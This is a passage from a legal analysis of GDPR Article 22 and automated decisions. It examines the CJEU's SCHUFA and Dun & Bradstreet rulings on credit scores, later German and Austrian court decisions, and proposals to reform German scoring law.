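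Hildebrandt also argued that laws on AI will miss simple programs with fixed rules if they cover only systems that learn from data. The employer could reject 800 people with one line of code that excludes anyone without a degree, and the effect on them would be just as great.

### How wide should "decision" be?

The most direct solution is to treat the early steps as decisions. Davis and Schwemer argued for this in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (2023), while the SCHUFA litigation was pending. They considered a tool that finds similar past cases to help an official decide on a welfare benefit. On their reading, "decision" includes a recommendation or other measure that leads to a particular result for someone, so a solely automated decision can come before a human one.

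One argument for treating an automated step as a decision in itself relies on recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure", and on the GDPR's aim of protecting fundamental rights. On this view, it would be absurd if inconsequential human involvement somewhere in the process were enough to avoid Article 22. The CJEU has since accepted that a credit score can itself be a decision in some circumstances.

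The opposing argument starts from the word "solely", which seems to exclude decisions in which computers only help people. If every influential output counted as a decision, the restriction would reach ordinary decision support, which the legislature seems unlikely to have intended. For example, hospital software might mark a possible tumour on a scan that a radiologist then examines. If the mark is itself a significant decision, it is based on health data, so the hospital would have to satisfy the extra limit in Article 22(4). The patient would also gain a right to human intervention, even though a specialist was already going to examine the scan.

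Davis and Schwemer anticipated the objection that their reading made "solely" superfluous. They replied that the human decision is still outside Article 22 and that only the automated step before it can be covered. Even then, that step must have legal or similarly significant effects, which excludes many minor outputs. They also saw an advantage in having courts look at the effect of the automated step, because nobody would then have to judge whether human involvement was "meaningful", a test for which they found no justification in the text.

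This answers the textual objection but raises the question of meaningful involvement again. To know how much a recommendation affected someone, a court has to find out what the human did with it. Davis and Schwemer accept this when they say the automated contribution is larger where the human one is small. The radiologist's software may therefore fall outside their reading, but a court could establish that only by examining the radiologist's work, which is the inquiry they hoped to avoid.

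A narrower rule seems easier to defend, under which an automated step would count as a decision if it settled something significant that no human would later reconsider. The employer's filter would count as a decision for the 780, and so would the sorting into permanent and temporary piles if recruiters could not move files between them. A score shown to a recruiter who reads the whole application would not. The rule is less helpful when a recruiter receives 200 files in order of score, reads the top 50 closely and skims the rest.

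Adams-Prassl doubts that any general rule can work across fields as different as consumer credit, healthcare and employment, and prefers targeted bans combined with other safeguards. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who find work through apps, includes a targeted rule of this kind, requiring a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Naming the decision removes much of the doubt about which step counts, but a manager who sees only the accounts that software has flagged still depends on the software to determine whom to consider.

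## What did the SCHUFA ruling decide about credit scores that lenders follow?

On 7 December 2023, in its first interpretation of Article 22, the CJEU held that a credit score one company calculates can itself be the automated decision if a lender, as a separate company, relies on it heavily enough. This partly answers the question Binns and Veale had raised about where the decision lies in a process with several stages.

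### A loan refused in 2018

In July 2018 a woman known in the proceedings as OQ applied to the German lender TeamBank for €5,000. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the credit agency SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing any payments.

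SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved, but it does not lend money itself. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

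The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and OQ challenged that decision in the Wiesbaden Administrative Court. In October 2021 the court asked the CJEU whether the automated calculation of such a score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

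The Wiesbaden judges leaned towards treating the score itself as an automated decision, because otherwise nobody would owe OQ a proper explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but said it had made no decision. The bank had made a decision without knowing how the score was produced.

### The Court's reasoning

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU examined the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn, starting with "decision" (paragraphs 44 to 46). The Court concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, because the article refers to significant as well as legal effects and recital 71 refers to a "measure".

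Advocate General Pikamäe (2023), who gave the Court an independent opinion before the judges ruled, also favoured a broad concept of a decision. But he wrote in *Conclusions de l'avocat général* that a decision must be binding, unlike a recommendation, which in principle has no legal or factual consequences. The Court did not repeat this requirement, which matters because an agency can always call its score a recommendation.

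The Court dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph (47). Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated in its question, so the Court treated the condition as met. This reasoning is thin, because a human can still have a say when a computer profiles someone. Advocate General Pikamäe had been more careful, noting that nothing in the facts suggested that a person had individually and decisively assessed the scores.

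The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal of credit, which means the score significantly affects the applicant (paragraphs 48 to 50). The Court therefore held that where a score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit, calculating it is itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it (paragraph 52). An agency whose scores meet the test therefore needs one of the three exceptions, whether or not anyone has complained.

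Finally, the Court saw a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented if scoring counted only as a preparatory act and the lender's refusal as the only decision (paragraphs 61 to 63). The agency would not have to qualify for an exception, provide the safeguards or observe the limit on sensitive data, even though its score had largely determined the outcome. The applicant could not demand that the agency explain the logic behind the score, and the lender generally would not have that information.

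The Court's argument holds even if a lender could obtain the explanation from the agency by contract, as SCHUFA's side might reply. The contract would supply the missing information, but the agency would still be free of the other restrictions.

### Why the bank clerk drops out

The ruling changes which company's process has to be "solely" automated for Article 22 to apply. If the score is the decision, a court looks at SCHUFA, where no human assesses the applicant, instead of having to find out what the bank's staff did before the bank refused.

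| Condition in Article 22(1) | If the bank's refusal is the decision | If SCHUFA's score is the decision |
|---|---|---|
| There is a decision | Yes, the refusal | Yes, the score |
| It is based solely on automated processing | Depends on what the bank's staff did | Yes, because nobody at SCHUFA assesses the applicant |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, the applicant does not get the loan | Depends on how strongly the bank draws on the score |

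The bank's behaviour now counts only towards the last condition. The Court therefore did not need to ask, and did not ask, whether a clerk at TeamBank had read OQ's file or had the authority to lend to her anyway, or how long the clerk had spent on the case.

A bank's clerks can still indirectly affect whether Article 22 applies to the score. If they read every file and often lend to people with poor scores, the bank is not drawing strongly on the score, so calculating it may not count as a decision. Even then, their review does not make SCHUFA's score a human decision. If clerks approve every proposed refusal, the bank relies on the score as much as it would without them.

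This is close to what Davis and Schwemer had proposed and has the same weakness, since a court measuring a bank's reliance on the score will often still end up examining the clerk's work.

The approach also makes the agency's duties depend on how its clients use the score. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot pointed out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion but not when another treats it as one factor among several. Yet the agency has to inform people before it knows how a client, which may be a bank, landlord, employer or insurer, will use the score.

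Genicot suggested that one solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. He pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are used for. This approach is attractive as a disclosure rule but harder to defend as a reading of Article 22, because it would prohibit even a score that every lender ignored, unless one of the article's exceptions applied.

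### How far the ruling reaches

Lawyers interpret the judgment differently. *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, by Lölfing and Boardman, states the wide reading in its title. On that reading, any automated step in credit, jobs or housing might qualify as a decision if a later decision-maker relies on it heavily. The argument for this is that the Court's broad concept of "decision" does not depend on anything specific to lending.

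Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* reads the ruling more narrowly. It says the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person at the bank makes the final decision on the loan, provided that person really deliberates and does not just pretend to review the case. This fairly describes the bank's own position. It is less convincing for the agency, because the Court considered how strongly the bank draws on the score, not only who signs the refusal.

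Under either reading, it remains unclear how much reliance is enough. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, Hoffmann (2023) welcomed the ruling for closing gaps where three parties are involved, but noted that it left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove that it has.

The English wording adds to the uncertainty because "draws strongly" could describe a bank that gives the score a lot of weight among other factors. In German, the language of the case, the contract must depend "maßgeblich" on the score, which is closer to "decisively", and the Court also wrote of a "determining role". A score that changes the outcome in only a few close cases probably does not meet this standard.

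The Court also did not examine the evidence that lenders relied on the scores. The phrase "in almost all cases" came from the Wiesbaden court, and the CJEU does not find facts in preliminary ruling proceedings. A high refusal rate can also overstate the score's influence, because people with poor scores often have other financial problems. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores. If staff who never saw the scores would have refused 900 of them anyway because of low income or heavy debts, the score changed the answer for 70 people. If staff would have refused only 200 of them, the score changed the answer for 770 people, with the same 97% refusal rate.

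The Wiesbaden court described something closer to the second situation. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the court observed that lenders nearly always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores, even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

The ruling's implications for a bank that calculates and uses its own score are less clear. The Court tied its concern about circumvention to a situation with three parties, and its answer refers to a credit agency and a "third party". A bank that builds its own model has the information an applicant needs, so one of the Court's main arguments doesn't apply. However, the broad concept of "decision" doesn't require two companies to be involved, and an internal score can determine the outcome of an application just as firmly as an external one.

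### Courts disagree about "draws strongly"

German courts have split over what a claimant must show. PayTechLaw describes several regional courts, the courts of first instance in such cases, as taking the wide view. In May 2024 the Leipzig court thought an abstract risk of determining influence was enough. In March 2025 the Bamberg court inferred such influence from SCHUFA's sale of the score and from banks' letters, and awarded €1,000. A month later the Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three judgments.

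Bremen's regional court also ruled against SCHUFA. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reported that the claimant had been unable to rent a home or get insurance because of his score, and that he received €1,000.

In 2025, the higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich read the ruling narrowly. They required specific proof that the score had determined a particular decision, and they rejected any general presumption that it had. They also noted that German lending law requires banks to consider income, assets and other factors.

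That last point is weak evidence, because a duty to consider income does not show that a bank gave it any weight. But the higher courts are right that the CJEU's test concerns actual reliance and contains no presumption. According to PayTechLaw, people have so far sued only SCHUFA. This makes reliance hard to prove, because the bank has the best evidence of how it used the score and is not a party to the case. Most claimants therefore lose under a strict burden of proof, while a presumption would require SCHUFA to disprove reliance when it may not know how the bank used the score.

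When OQ's case returned to the Wiesbaden administrative court, TeamBank argued that the score was only one factor alongside income and existing debts. But the bank requested a SCHUFA score for every application and used a version built specially for this loan product. According to PPC Land, the court found this reliance enough for Article 22 to apply, whatever other factors played a part.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has reached the opposite conclusion. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. In January 2022, Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to do so. In November 2025, a lower court upheld the order, finding that the score was a decisive factor in how the agency's clients dealt with their customers. The agency objected that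 it was not enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime".

On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the November judgment because the lower court had not established that any concrete decision about the man existed. The mere possibility of one was not enough, since without a concrete decision nobody could say whether the score had determined it or how it had affected him.

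This fits the CJEU's wording, but it means that someone who suspects they were refused a contract because of a score may need the lender's records before they can demand an explanation from the agency. A court can ask the lender for those records, but a person writing to a credit agency usually can't.

### What the agency has to explain

The SCHUFA judgment allowed people to use the right to an explanation against credit agencies but, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, did not determine the scope of that right. The CJEU determined its scope on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

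A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the contract would have cost €10 a month and that the customer's credit score was in fact good. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court had already found in a final decision that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The parties still disputed what she was entitled to receive.

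The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to that person's data. A general account of how credit scoring works would not tell a customer with a good score why she failed the check.

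In a circular on the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), stressed that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a description of every step is a sufficiently clear explanation. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two fewer recent credit enquiries.

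A company can no longer refuse to explain a credit score simply by citing trade secrecy. If it believes the explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The Wiesbaden court applied this standard to SCHUFA on 19 November 2025, according to PPC Land's dating. (IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) gives 19 December, which is also the date of the court's press release.) SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used, explain why they help to predict repayment, rank them by influence and describe how different data would have changed the score. It must also explain why a score of 85.96% counted as a high risk. It does not have to disclose its formulas. The Hesse commissioner, who had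 sided with SCHUFA in 2020, must now act against SCHUFA but can choose how.

The Wiesbaden court allowed appeals against its judgment. Even if the judgment stands, more than seven years after being refused a loan OQ gets only an explanation of a score that SCHUFA says it has already erased. The judgment does not give her the loan or require a person to reconsider the refusal.

SCHUFA had announced a simpler score in April 2025. Blasek (2025) reported that its older scores for six industries drew on more than 250 criteria. The new one has 12, with published points that people can add up themselves. The factors PwC Legal lists include the number of credit cards, the age of the oldest one and the consumer's own age. The Wiesbaden judges used the announcement against SCHUFA. They saw no plausible reason to keep the old score secret when the company was about to publish how the new one worked.

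The CJEU's ruling may not have caused this change, since SCHUFA says its transparency campaign began in 2022, before the ruling. The new score is still calculated automatically, even though anyone can check it by hand. If lenders follow it closely enough, Article 22 applies to it as it did to the old score.

### Which exception can a credit agency use?

If an agency's score counts as a decision, the agency must also show that it is permitted to make that decision. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a case in September 2025 that shows how hard this can be. In October 2023 a man applied to an Austrian energy company through an agent. Within one minute the company welcomed him as a customer and then rejected him because of his credit rating. By his account, the agency KSV1870 had given him a score of 403. Higher scores meant greater risk, and the company appeared to refuse anyone with 400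 or more.

KSV1870 argued that its score was only a recommendation. The authority disagreed and found that the score and the refusal were each an automated decision. It also held that the CJEU's interpretation applied to events before December 2023, because the Court had not restricted its ruling to later events.

The authority accepted that the energy company's automated refusal was necessary for entering into a contract, which is an exception under Article 22(2). The company received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. At 30 minutes each, even 6,000 manual checks would take 3,000 hours, the monthly work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870, however, had no contract with the man and did not intend to make one. It also had neither his consent nor a law authorising the decision, so its scoring was unlawful.

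So KSV1870, which supplied the score, had breached Article 22, but the company that rejected the man had not. Both had also broken their duties to inform him. The authority banned KSV1870 from calculating his creditworthiness scores for automated decisions without his consent.

Both parts of this result are open to argument. The figure of 3,000 hours is based on staff checking every applicant, but they could check only those the software proposed to refuse. If that were one in ten, the work would take 300 hours and require fewer than two employees. KSV1870 could argue that it might rely on the energy company's contract, because the English and French texts of the contract exception refer to a contract with "a" data controller, not expressly the one making the decision. The German text, which has "the" controller, supports the authority's position.

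Lenders do not necessarily have to stop using scores from an agency without a valid exception. PayTechLaw reports that the prevailing view among German legal writers is that unlawful transmission of a score does not automatically make the recipient's use of it unlawful. A bank that knows the transmission was unlawful is in a worse position.

Germany could permit the agencies' scoring by legislation, using the exception for decisions that national law authorises. The only provision SCHUFA could rely on for this in OQ's case was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient, since it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that assessment to the Wiesbaden court but said that if section 31 is incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA has no legal basis and breaches the prohibition.

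A government bill would have added section 37a, a specific basis for scoring, but the bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. Blasek still considered reform in that direction unavoidable, and two years after the ruling PayTechLaw wrote that the legislature was still working on the provision.

The federation of German consumer organisations, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, wants the law to state that credit scores are in principle decisive for the companies that use them. That would settle the dispute over "draws strongly" in consumers' favour, but it would also cover some lenders that look beyond the score. The federation also wants any company that refuses a contract or offers worse terms because of a score to tell the customer the score, who calculated it and what part it played. Applicants would then have the evidence that the courts in Nuremberg, Munich and Vienna have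 asked for.
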